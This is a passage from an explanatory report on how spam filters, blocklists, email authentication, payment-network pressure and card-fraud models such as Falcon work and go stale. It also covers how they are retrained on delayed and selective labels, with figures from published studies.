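| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
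| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a numerical address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |

Most of the tricks became rarer after filters began detecting them, but a rule lasts longer when it detects something the spammer needs. The tricks that vanished seem easy to abandon, since a spammer can correct an invalid date or stop using capitals by changing a line or two in the mailing software. Several of the features that persisted concern the way a sending computer identifies itself, and they are typical of hijacked home computers. Spammers relied on these machines to send mail in bulk and could not easily make each one look like a proper mail server.

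A filter faces many spammers at once, and some of them keep using old methods. In 2010 the newest rule set was the best match for about 60 per cent of spam, but more than 15 per cent better matched the 2007 release, and each of the older releases was the best match for some. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using old mailing software or still believed the old tricks worked.

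The study probably overstates how much of the change SpamAssassin caused. Developers write rules for spam that already exists, and campaigns end for other reasons, so matches would tend to fall after a release even if spammers did not react to it. For example, the use of formatting tags to disguise words began to decline in this archive at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's rules against it came out in June 2004. Other filters may have driven that decline. But anyone can download SpamAssassin and score a message before sending it, so spammers could plausibly have responded to its rules deliberately.

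The method has other limits. The researchers switched off every rule that needed outside information, such as lists of known spamming computers, because they could not recover the lists' earlier contents, so the real filter would have caught more. Spam traps also miss messages that spammers send only to chosen people or tune for a particular provider. Counting matched rules favours a release with many rules, such as 3.2.0 with 636, although the researchers got similar results when they compared total scores. The archive contained no legitimate mail, so they could not measure how many false positives each release would have caused.

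### Evidence that spam changes slowly

Terry Sullivan's 2004 analysis, *The Myth of Spam Volatility*, used the same filter to argue nearly the opposite. Its data came from Thomas Juntunen (2004), who had kept all the spam he received since late 2000 and had run about 12,000 messages through SpamAssassin. Calais Guerra and colleagues report that Sullivan analysed 2,500 messages.

Sullivan used principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping measurements into a few that preserve as much of the variation between messages as possible. One combined measurement captured 70 per cent of the variation and stayed the same over time, while a second captured 16 per cent and changed. Most of what distinguished one spam message from another was therefore the same in 2003 as in 2000, and Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

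This is useful evidence against the idea that spam is new every month, but the method would miss completely new tricks, because SpamAssassin's rules detect only those its developers know about. The data also come from one man's mailbox, which is a narrow sample.

In 2006 Pu and Webb tracked individual spamming tricks over time, again using SpamAssassin. They called a trick "extinct" if its use fell to zero or nearly zero, and said it "co-existed" with filters if spammers kept using it despite detection. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages received between 2003 and 2007. They report that 48 per cent of Pu and Webb's tests showed extinction, 13 per cent showed co-existence, and 39 per cent were erratic or mixed. In their own data the figures were 51, 31 and 18 per cent.

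The finding that about half of the tricks died out within a few years is limited evidence of rapid change. Pu and Webb never published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own, which also counted a trick as extinct if it hardly ever appeared in their mail. The older study also used the rules from a single 2005 release. Such a list contains tricks that spammers had already tried, so it shows old tricks fading well but is a poor guide to when new ones arrive.

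The strongest evidence that spammers were not winning comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme supported by the US government. From 2005 to 2007, it tested spam filters on real mail in the order it arrived. Each filter scored a message, received the correct answer and adjusted itself before scoring the next.

*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) reports tests on new mail from two people whose older mail had been used in the 2005 tests. One person's old messages dated from 2003 and 2004, and the new ones from October 2005 to April 2006. This person's spam had increased by about half, so Cormack removed some of it to give both sets the same size and proportion of spam. The new mail was no harder to filter than the old, and he concluded that "spammers have not defeated content-based filters". The best and the median filters had also improved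 since the previous year, which might have hidden an improvement by spammers. But the TREC researchers had also compared old and new filters on old and new mail, and the age of the mail made no material difference.

The undergraduate project *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* similarly found that, in practice, SpamAssassin's effectiveness stayed roughly constant over two years in which both spam and the filter changed.

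TREC was an easy test in one respect, because the spammers had never seen its filters and had no reason to tune their messages against them, whereas Hotmail's opponents could test their messages on Hotmail. The results show that spam in general did not become harder to recognise in those years, but they leave open how well the winning filter would have worked if millions of people had used it and spammers had tried to beat it.

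### Why a filter goes stale when most spam stays the same

The researchers who found that the age of the mail made no difference also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Both results can be true because the first concerns filters that keep learning. Such a filter makes some mistakes on a new trick but recovers once it is given the right answers, whereas a filter that has stopped learning keeps making the same mistakes. A filter that keeps learning can recover as well in 2006 as in 2003, provided that the new tricks are no harder to learn than the old ones were.

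The slow change Sullivan describes can also make a good filter much worse. Suppose a filter misses 2 per cent of spam, and over the next month spammers rewrite 5 per cent of their messages so thoroughly that it misses all of them. It still misses 2 per cent of the unchanged 95 per cent, so it now misses 6.9 per cent of all spam, and users see more than three times as much as before.

A SpamBayes developer found a larger effect in an early test, described in the mailing-list discussion *incremental training strategies*. The developer trained the filter on 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then tested it on the next 8,000 of each. The error rate was 1 or 2 per cent without retraining and 0.1 or 0.2 per cent with retraining after every 200 messages. Some of that gain must have come from more examples, since the retrained filter eventually learned from three times as much mail.

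Martins da Cruz and Cormack avoided this problem by always training on one month of mail and varying only its age. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen spam message would get a lower score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. In the first mailbox, which belonged to an English speaker, this was 0.02 per cent when the training mail came from the month just before the test, and between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent when it was six or seven months old. In the second, which belonged to someone in France, it rose only from about 0.015 to 0.025 per cent over some ten months, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

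Filters don't all go stale at the same rate. The researchers concluded that a filter trained on fairly old mail remains acceptable in some circumstances, contrary to the common belief that only recent messages will do. They also found that the text of messages became outdated faster than the headers. They tentatively attributed this to spammers rewriting the text while still sending it through the same kind of network of hijacked computers. This fits the SpamAssassin results, in which signs that spam came from those computers persisted longer than many other tricks.

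Late labels cause a milder form of the same problem. For part of the tests in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack (2006) withheld each message's correct label until the filter had scored, on average, another 500 to 1,000 messages, or several days of mail. Across all four collections, the error of the filter that had done best with immediate labels rose from about 0.03 to 0.19 per cent, on the same measure that Martins da Cruz and Cormack used.

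Drift was probably not the main cause of that increase. When answers arrive late, a filter with little earlier training also has to score the first several hundred messages with hardly any guidance. A team from Humboldt University in Berlin, which had trained its filter extensively beforehand, got excellent results in several of the delayed tests. For the filter that had done best with immediate answers, error rose most steeply on a collection of Chinese mail that was otherwise by far the easiest. It rose about nineteenfold there, but nearly doubled in the mailbox that Cormack had compared across the years.

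A filter should also retain what it learned from old spam, because old spam returns. Fawcett counted words week by week in one archive of spam from 2002 and found several overlapping patterns. Words such as "free" and "click" came and went all year, the vocabulary of a Nigerian money scam surged in a single week, and "christmas" appeared towards the end of the year, as it presumably does every year. A filter that retains only the last month has to relearn Christmas spam each December. It is also exposed to the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game, in which the spammer went back to old words once the filter had forgotten them.

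Calais Guerra and colleagues therefore proposed running old and new filters together. Martins da Cruz and Cormack tried a simpler approach, adding new mail to the training set without removing the old, which worked better than not updating the filter. The gain was largest when they added both spam and legitimate mail. Adding only one kind made the filter worse at recognising the other.

A filter's design seems to age more slowly than its training data. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes tests in which one team compared its new designs with one that had hardly changed since 2003. The best new design was two to three times as accurate, but the old one, after learning from the new mail, still worked well enough to serve as a baseline.

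A filter can also work well with fewer fresh labels than Hotmail's. In one task from the same round of tests, a filter could request the correct labels for only a limited number of messages. Sculley and Wachman's filter requested labels for the messages it classified with the least confidence, and it performed nearly as well as it did when it received every label. Most spam resembles messages the filter has already been trained on, so people's time is better spent labeling the few messages that don't.

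## Measures against spam that do not read the message

Earlier checks can stop much of the spam before it reaches a content filter. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examines the mail arriving in October and November 2008 at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider ran its content filter last, after several checks that used fewer resources. For most of the period, those checks stopped between 32 and 56 per cent of the spam.

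Some checks refused mail from computers with a bad record or mail to addresses that did not exist. Another, called greylisting, rejected the first delivery attempt from an unfamiliar sender. A proper mail server tries again a little later, but a lot of spamming software did not.

Clayton's figures show that a provider's overall catch rate reflects its earlier checks as well as its classifier. The content filter might have caught much of the spam those checks blocked, so the figures don't show how much would have reached inboxes without them.

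### Blocklists and hijacked computers

Every computer that sends mail has a numerical IP address. Spammers can write whatever they like in a message, but the receiving server needs the sending computer's real address to hold a connection with it. A blocklist is a shared list of addresses that have sent spam. The server checks the address of each computer that connects against the list and can refuse mail from a listed address without reading it. Halon's *Anti-spam and Spam Filters* (2024), a short history by an email software company, dates the first organisation devoted to this kind of work, MAPS, to the mid-to-late 1990s.

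Reputation systems are a graded version of the same idea. They record how much wanted and unwanted mail each address or domain has sent, and the filter counts that history for or against a new message. Both methods cause false positives, for example when an honest company takes over an address that a spammer once used.

Spammers responded to blocklists by changing addresses. Providers updated most blocklists hourly, so some spammers bought enough capacity to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed, then moved to another. Blocklists also pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, according to *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), a study of the spam business. Spammers rarely infected the computers themselves and instead rented them from specialists, one of whom charged $3 per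 computer per month.

Internet providers then began to block port 25, the channel that home computers use to send mail directly. Where a provider blocked only outgoing traffic, some spammers sent that traffic through an unblocked machine and had the replies go to the blocked one. The mail then appeared to come from the blocked machine.

Blocklists still caught most infected computers quickly. In March and April 2008, researchers who had infiltrated a botnet called Storm checked its machines against one popular blocklist. Of 40,864 machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on the list at some point. About three-quarters of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Most machines that stayed off the list never delivered anything. But a blocklist protects only the providers that use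 it, and many mail servers accepted spam from machines as readily after they were listed as before.

### The disconnection of McColo

On 11 November 2008, two network companies cut off McColo, a Californian firm that rented out servers, after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. Some of those servers had been controlling six major botnets. The computers in these botnets stayed infected but no longer received instructions. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, observed that the infected computers started sending spam again when another network briefly reconnected McColo.

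Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent, but other organisations reported falls of 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from organisations that counted spam only after blocklists had removed some of it. Clayton's data fit that explanation. At the British provider, spam stopped by a blocklist fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. Mail to non-existent addresses, which had reached 900,000 messages on some days, dropped to about 50,000 a day. Simple checks were therefore already stopping much of the spam that disappeared, so users would have noticed a smaller change in their inboxes than the headlines suggested.

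Spam volume began to rise again after two weeks. In December, Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) gave two companies' estimates, one putting spam at less than half its earlier level and the other at around two-thirds. Google's figures showed a full recovery by the second half of March 2009, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), though eWeek reported that the security firm MessageLabs dated it to February. By either date, spam took three or four months to recover from the largest single blow against it in those years.

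The recovery was fairly quick because the botnets' operators needed only new servers and a way to reconnect with machines they had already infected. Google's security staff thought the operators were also reorganising so that losing one hosting company could not stop them again.

### Checking which domain sent a message

Email was designed without any check on the sender's name. Anyone could send a message under a bank's name, and a filter that trusted the bank's mail would let it through. Three standards now let the receiver check whether a message came from a domain such as bank.example, using records that the domain's owner publishes in the internet's public directory of domain names.

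- **Sender Policy Framework (SPF)** is a list of the computers allowed to send mail for the domain. The receiver compares it with the IP address of the computer that has connected.
- **DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)** is a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key from the domain's records. A valid signature shows that a server holding the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
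- **Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC)** connects those checks to the name the reader sees.

DMARC is needed because SPF checks a return address that most people never look at. A fraudster can register fraud.example, list a server for it, and send a message that passes SPF for fraud.example while displaying bank.example as the sender. DMARC requires the displayed domain to match one that has passed SPF or DKIM. Here only fraud.example can pass, so the message fails. The bank specifies in its DMARC record whether the receiver should then do nothing, quarantine the message or reject it.

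These checks establish who sent a message, but not whether it is spam. Spammers can publish valid records for domains they own, and they quickly did. When Microsoft and others released Sender ID, a relative of SPF, in 2004, more spammers than legitimate senders used it at first. Setting up a record for a newly registered domain is easy, and spammers stood to benefit because a naive filter might treat a passed check as a sign of honesty.

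Authentication helps when it is combined with reputation. A spammer can pass authentication with a new domain, but that domain has no good history, and the spammer can no longer exploit a bank's good history by forging its domain. A filter can then safely give more weight to a trusted sender's record, which should also reduce false positives.

Adoption was slow when it was voluntary and faster when it was required. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of 12 million domains, found SPF records on 56.5 per cent of them. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and set it to reject failing messages. The share of agencies using it rose from about 14 per cent to over 91 per cent within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

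### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo could impose rules on much of the rest of the world, because few businesses can do without access to their users. Kumaran (2023) announced the rules in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, and they took effect from February 2024. They apply to anyone who sends around 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in a day. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that a sender who reaches that number once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

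Bulk senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and make sure the displayed domain matches the domain verified by SPF or DKIM. The DMARC policy can be "none", so a company can comply without asking anyone to block mail that impersonates it. Marketing messages must offer one-click unsubscribing. Google also tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 per cent, and never to let it reach 0.3 per cent. Failing authentication can get mail rejected or sent to the spam folder. A high complaint rate makes delivery to the inbox less likely and disqualifies the sender from Google's help with delivery problems. Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025.

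Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures reported by Dark Reading. The number of domains adding DMARC records each month rose from about 55,000 in 2023 to 110,000 in the third quarter of 2024.

These figures measure compliance, and spammers can comply with the authentication rules too. The complaint limit is harder for them to meet, but Google has not published its effect separately. The number of scams reaching inboxes is a more relevant measure. 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reported that 35 per cent fewer reached Gmail inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But over the same year Google had also introduced a language model that blocked 20 per cent more spam, and the published figures don't separate its effect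 from that of the new rules.

### What a million messages earn

In 2008, researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet to find out how many people buy from spam. Storm's controllers used a layer of infected computers to relay orders to the other infected machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight computers in that layer and changed some of the orders they relayed, so that links in the spam led to a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy took no money or card details, and the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

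| Stage of the 26-day pharmacy campaign | Number | Messages sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 1 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Sales | 28 | 12.4 million |

The researchers also had Storm send spam to test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. These rates reflect all of each provider's defences combined. Hotmail refused delivery of most of the messages, while Gmail accepted many and moved them to the junk folder.

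If every recipient had been as well protected as Gmail's users, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of them would have had to produce a visit to account for the campaign's traffic. That is implausible, so most visitors presumably had weaker filters or looked in their junk folders. The large providers had already made their own users nearly worthless to this campaign, which depended on recipients elsewhere.

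The 28 sales came to $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. Spammers usually work on commission for an online shop, and if the shop keeps half, the spammer earns $3.93 per million. Hiring somebody to send the messages cost just under $80 per million at the time. A spammer who paid that price would have lost about $76 on every million.

Storm kept advertising the pharmacy, so somebody was probably making money. The researchers suspected that the botnet's owners were running the campaign themselves, partly because it used the same address lists as the spam that spread the infection. If so, their main expense would be the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers estimated that they had seen 1.5 per cent of the botnet. If the whole botnet sold at the same rate and sent spam continuously for a year, sales would come to about $3.5 million, of which the owners would keep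 $1.75 million.

If the owners' costs were $300,000 a year, defences could put them out of business without stopping every message. Cutting sales by five-sixths would reduce the owners' income to about $292,000, below their costs. If one message in 1,000 had been getting through, reducing that to one in 6,000 would be enough.

A spammer can respond by sending six times as many messages, but this works only if extra messages are nearly free. Content filters reduce what each message earns, while blocklists make volume more expensive because a spammer needs a constant supply of machines that are not yet listed. Extra messages may also earn less, since Storm's 348 million messages went to only 214 million addresses. But spam also helped to supply new machines. In another Storm campaign, which offered a fake electronic postcard, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program on the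 linked site, and the researchers estimated that such campaigns could infect between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day.

Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and a campaign with the same underlying success rate could easily have produced 20 or 38 by chance. Other products may also sell better, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns. For this campaign, the gap between $4 and $80 is too wide to be explained by that uncertainty, but the estimate of the owners' profit is much weaker.

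### Following the money to the banks

Some of the same researchers then looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from spam, visited the sites, and grouped those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software by the organisation behind them. They also bought from the sites and obtained bank records for 76 of the purchases.

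One advertisement for Viagra shows how spread out the business was. A botnet sent the message, which linked to a domain registered in Russia. The server that looked up the domain was in China, the shop's web server was in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. The buyer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the tablets came from India.

Most of these pieces were easy to replace. A domain could cost less than a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies. But a shop that takes cards needs an acquiring bank, and few banks were willing to handle this trade. Three banks served the sites behind more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and a bank that closed one could keep money it had held back to cover refunds.

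Card networks and brand owners soon acted on this weakness. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and raised its fines. Brand owners made test purchases, identified the bank that took the money, and complained to the card network. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales organisations over two years and made 429 successful purchases. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

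One manufacturer complained about every seller of pirated copies of its software, then about every new account the sellers opened, until no bank wanted their business. By late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum was reporting that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed. But a few survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, so it had no grounds to complain about them.

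Pharmacies were more resilient. In 13 per cent of cases where a complaint closed a pharmacy's account, McCoy and colleagues could not buy from that pharmacy again. This compares with 18 per cent for accounts that closed without a known complaint, so complaints did not make pharmacies noticeably more likely to shut. Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost a large seller more than $1 million in withheld funds. Many sellers also began to disguise their trade. The share of pharmacy payments with a false business category, such as cosmetics or groceries, rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2012.

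Sellers also tried to identify the test buyers by telephoning customers or demanding identity documents and prescriptions. Like spam filters, these checks risked false positives, in this case by turning away genuine customers. After one pharmacy began to ask new customers for photo identification, a spammer working for it complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through.

Pressure on banks works only if it is continuous. McCoy later traced counterfeit luxury goods to three large Chinese banks in 97 per cent of cases, according to the Florida radio station WUSF (2016). Banks closed the accounts after complaints, but the sellers came back, often at the same bank. *Priceless* measured only whether the sellers could still take payment, not whether pressure on banks reduced the amount of spam.

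### Fraud that needs only one victim

The arithmetic of the Storm campaign depends on each sale being small, so it does not hold for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to transfer money. The *2025 Cyberthreat Report* (2025) from Sendmarc, which sells email authentication, puts losses from this fraud at almost $3 billion.

Suppose a fraudster spends $5 worth of effort on each message, and without a filter one in 1,000 would persuade a company to pay a false invoice for $50,000. Each message would then earn $50 on average, about 13 million times as much as one of Storm's. A filter would have to stop nine in ten messages for the fraudster to only break even.

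The other defences are also least suited to stopping these messages. The fraudster sends too few to end up on a blocklist. DMARC can stop somebody from using a supplier's exact domain, but not from registering one that looks similar or breaking into the supplier's real account. The victim pays by bank transfer, so there is no card-processing account for a brand owner to trace. If a language model can write a convincing personalised message for a cent instead of $5, the filter has to stop all but one in 5,000 to make the fraud unprofitable.

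## How a card-fraud model scores a payment and is retrained

In 1992 HNC Software, a company in San Diego, introduced Falcon, a program that scores card payments for fraud in real time. Until then, card issuers had relied heavily on customers to report lost or stolen cards, and then closed the accounts. This did little to stop fraud with counterfeit cards or cards stolen from the post, because the customer might not notice until the next monthly statement.

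Some issuers also had rules that flagged an account when a few figures passed fixed limits. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998), HNC's patent on the method behind Falcon, uses a hypothetical example to illustrate the problem with such rules, which HNC hoped to replace. With one pair of limits, a rule catches 20 per cent of frauds and raises 200 false alarms for each one it catches. With another pair, it raises 20 false alarms for each fraud it catches, but catches only 8 per cent of frauds.

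### From payment to score

Falcon scores a payment by comparing it with the customer's own habits. Its inputs include the amount, the time, the type of shop, the shop's postcode, and every payment the issuer approved or declined on the card in the past seven days. A profile summarises the previous six months. The patent also lists facts about the merchant, such as how many chargebacks it has received and how often its staff type in a card number instead of swiping the card.

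A $300 purchase of jewellery is unremarkable on its own, but it looks more suspicious if it is the third purchase in an hour, far from the customer's home state, and comes after two refusals at the same shop. Falcon has inputs for each of these circumstances.

The profile stores running averages, so the program does not have to look up months of old payments. Once a profile is six months old, the newest month counts for one-sixth of each average. If a customer's average purchase has been $40 and rises to $100 this month, the stored figure becomes 40 × 5/6 + 100 × 1/6, or $50. Falcon can therefore follow gradual changes in one customer's habits without retraining.

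The model is a neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a mathematical function to the total, and passes on the output. During training, the program repeatedly compares the network's score for a past payment with the correct answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Unlike a naive Bayes spam filter, a neural network can learn how combinations of inputs affect the score, so a large amount might raise the fraud score sharply at an unfamiliar shop at 3 a.m. but hardly at all at the customer's usual supermarket.

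HNC drew the training data from two years of payments and used about ten accounts without fraud for every account with it. It favoured payments from the first two days of each fraud, presumably because the model needed to detect fraud early.

If the score passes the threshold, the system flags the account. An analyst then sees the score, the main reasons for it, the recent payments and the customer's telephone number, and decides what to do. How much fraud this prevents depends on when the system calculates the score. The patent describes one version that runs at the end of the day and can stop only later payments on the card. Another scores each payment just after approval, so one suspicious payment gets through. The real-time version scores each payment before approval and can refuse it.

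The short time available to score a payment can still be a weakness. Microsoft's *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* says that an online shop's system has between 20 milliseconds and a second to decide, and that the shop generally approves the payment if the system takes too long.

Card-fraud detection still combines models with rules and human investigators. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on one that their industrial partner used every day. The terminal checks the PIN and the balance, and blocking rules refuse obvious fraud. The model and a second set of rules score a payment only after the issuer has authorised it. Investigators then phone the customers whose payments look most suspicious.

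Investigators write both sets of rules. The real rules are secret, but a typical one might give a score of 0.95 to any payment made within an hour of another on a different continent. Investigators can add or delete rules themselves, but they can change the model only through the labels they supply for retraining.

### Why banks pooled their data

A fraud model needs many examples of fraud, and most banks have few. The consultant Siegel (2024), in an account favourable to Falcon, points out that if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a bank has to collect 10 million payments to find 10,000 frauds. In 1992 a small group of competing banks, led by HNC, combined their records to train a shared model.

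Siegel says that almost 1 per cent of card transactions were fraudulent at the time and that the rate was rising. *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014) puts the figure for the United States at 0.18 per cent of card activity. Horan ran the fraud business at FICO, the credit-scoring company that later bought HNC. The two figures may measure different things, but at either rate a single bank would have had too few examples of the rarer kinds of fraud to learn from.

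Pooling also means that when a gang tries a new method at one bank, the resulting cases can help train the model that protects the others. Every bank that uses Falcon has to contribute its data. By 2024 more than 9,000 banks did, and Falcon screened payments on 2.6 billion cards, about two-thirds of the world's total.

Lowd and Meek's work on spam would suggest that when thousands of banks use the same model, a fraudster who finds a gap at one bank may be able to exploit it at the others, unless those banks' own rules close it.

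### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a model scores a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 70 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the good payments. That produces 700 true alerts and 4,995 false ones, so only about one flagged payment in eight is fraudulent.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before the model scores a payment, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. A fraud is 140 times as likely as a good payment to set off an alert (70 divided by 0.5), so after an alert the odds are 140 to 999, or about 1 to 7. If a spam filter had the same ratio of 140, the odds that a flagged email was spam would be 560 to 1, because spam is common enough that the odds start at 4 to 1.

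Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The middle row below shows the model just described, and the other rows show plausible results for it at a higher and a lower threshold. The last column compares blocking every flagged payment with approving everything, for the shop that loses £60 on a missed fraud and £20 on a refused customer.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Good payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud | Gain or loss from blocking all flagged payments |
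|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 999 (0.1%) | 33% | £10,020 gain |
| Middle | 700 | 4,995 (0.5%) | 12% | £57,900 loss |
| Low | 850 | 19,980 (2%) | 4% | £348,600 loss |

Each step down the table catches more fraud but adds more false alarms per additional fraud caught. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches 200 more frauds, with about 20 more false alarms for each. Going from the middle to the low one catches another 150, with about 100 more false alarms for each.

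The shop should therefore block payments only at the high threshold, but it can still use lower scores. Suppose it asks customers in the middle row for further proof of identity, and one honest customer in forty gives up. Each false alarm then costs 50p on average instead of £20, and all of them together cost about £2,500. If the check stops every thief, it saves £42,000.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that, because investigators have limited time, the most useful measure of a model is the share of its top alerts that turn out to be fraud. If too many alerts are false, investigators may start to ignore them.

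The rarity of fraud also makes the scores misleading. Engineers often train on a sample with extra fraud, as HNC did, because a model trained on 999 good payments for every fraudulent one learns little about fraud. Suppose they use ten good payments for every fraudulent one, and the model gives a new payment a 50 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The odds of fraud in the training sample were 1 to 10, so the evidence from this payment multiplied them by 10. Among real payments, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, a chance of about 1 per cent.

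Engineers can correct for this by adjusting the scores to match outcomes in a separate set of payments. Tax and colleagues warn that the correction can go wrong when fraudsters change tactics or the fraud rate shifts quickly. A threshold that worked last month may then be too high or too low, even if the model still ranks payments well.

### Labels that are few, late and selective

Hotmail could ask more than 100,000 volunteers a day to each label a randomly chosen message, and they labelled a large share as spam. If a bank asked 100,000 customers about one random payment each, it would find about 100 frauds. Investigators therefore spend their time on payments that the system flags as suspicious, and only those payments get labels quickly.

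A spam filter can reduce labelling work by requesting labels for the messages it classifies with the least confidence, as Sculley and Wachman's filter did. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think fraud investigators would ignore such requests, because checking a payment just to improve the model would take time away from checking more suspicious ones.

New kinds of fraud are hard for the model to learn. If it scores a fraudulent payment as safe, no investigator reviews the payment, and the bank finds out only when the cardholder disputes it, often weeks later. The system treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time, so a fraud that the cardholder never notices enters the training data labelled as a genuine payment.

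The disputes also under-represent small frauds. According to Siegel, FICO counts a payment that went through as fraud only if the cardholder formally confirms it. People are more likely to do this when the sum is large. Siegel considers the bias tolerable because small frauds cost less.

Blocked payments are even harder to label, because nobody sees how they would have turned out. Falcon's training data include them as frauds unless the customer objects and gets the payment approved. Many honest customers presumably just use another card, so their blocked payments stay in the data as frauds, and the next model learns to block similar ones. If blocked payments were left out, the training data would lose the frauds that the model catches most reliably, and a later model might no longer detect them.

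The usual remedy is to approve a few payments whatever their score, which can be cheap. Suppose the shop in the table uses the high threshold and approves one in fifty of the 1,499 flagged payments, or about 30. Ten are fraudulent and cost it £600, while the 20 honest sales bring in £400. The net cost is £200, but the shop gains only about 30 labels and still has to wait for the disputes. Tax and colleagues suggest favouring payments where the model is uncertain or the likely loss is small.

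### Training on two kinds of label

Investigators' labels are recent but cover only a small number of suspicious payments, while delayed labels cover nearly all payments but may be out of date. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, found that training a separate model on each kind of label and averaging the two scores works better than training one model on all the labels.

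The researchers tested this on payments by European cardholders. The larger of two datasets ran from September 2013 to January 2014 and held 21.8 million payments, or about 160,000 a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day and that the labels for all other payments arrived after seven days. Every day, they retrained one model on the last 700 checked payments and another on 16 days of older payments.

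Both models were random forests, each combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a payment, which the computer works out from the training data.

| Labels used for training | Correct alerts per 100, 2013–14 | Correct alerts per 100, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54 | 55 |
| Both kinds in one training set | 56 | 56 |
| Investigators' labels only | 61 | 60 |
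| Two separate models, averaged | 70 | 66 |

An investigator who picked payments at random would find about one fraud in every 500, so all four methods are far better than chance. In the larger dataset, the separate models detected 14 more frauds a day than the model trained on the combined set, with the same labels and the same number of investigators.

Pooling does badly because the 700 fresh labels have little effect among some 2.5 million older ones, whereas averaging gives the small model half the weight. The small model is also trained for a narrower task, telling fraud from honest payments that look like fraud, which is the distinction that matters at the top of the list. It would score ordinary payments poorly because its training data included hardly any.

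The researchers also joined months from different years to simulate a sudden change. When September 2014 directly followed October 2013, the model trained on the combined set fell from 76 correct alerts per 100 in the first month to 39 in the second, while the separate models fell from 79 to 59. In another pairing, both methods did better after the change, so an unfamiliar month can be easier.

The 2017 study repeated the work on more than 75 million online payments. It included an ideal model that received the correct label for every payment from the past week, information no bank could obtain. This model ranked payments best overall, but the two separate models still picked better alerts, so extra weight on the hard cases was more useful for picking alerts than complete labels.

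Another comparison tested whether retraining helps. It used the ten months of data from 2014 and 2015, with labels delayed by 15 days. A model trained once and never updated found fraud on 23 of every 100 cards checked, a model retrained daily on delayed labels found it on 24, and the two separate models found it on 38. Retraining on old labels helped very little here, while the investigators' fresh labels made a large difference. These are averages over the whole period, so the gap could have been wider towards the end.

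A standard statistical correction for biased samples, which gives less weight to over-represented kinds of payment, made matters worse. Suppose investigators check half of all very suspicious payments and 1 per cent of mildly suspicious ones. The correction counts each very suspicious payment one-fiftieth as much as a mildly suspicious one. The very suspicious payments are the most likely to be fraud, so the model learns less from its best examples.

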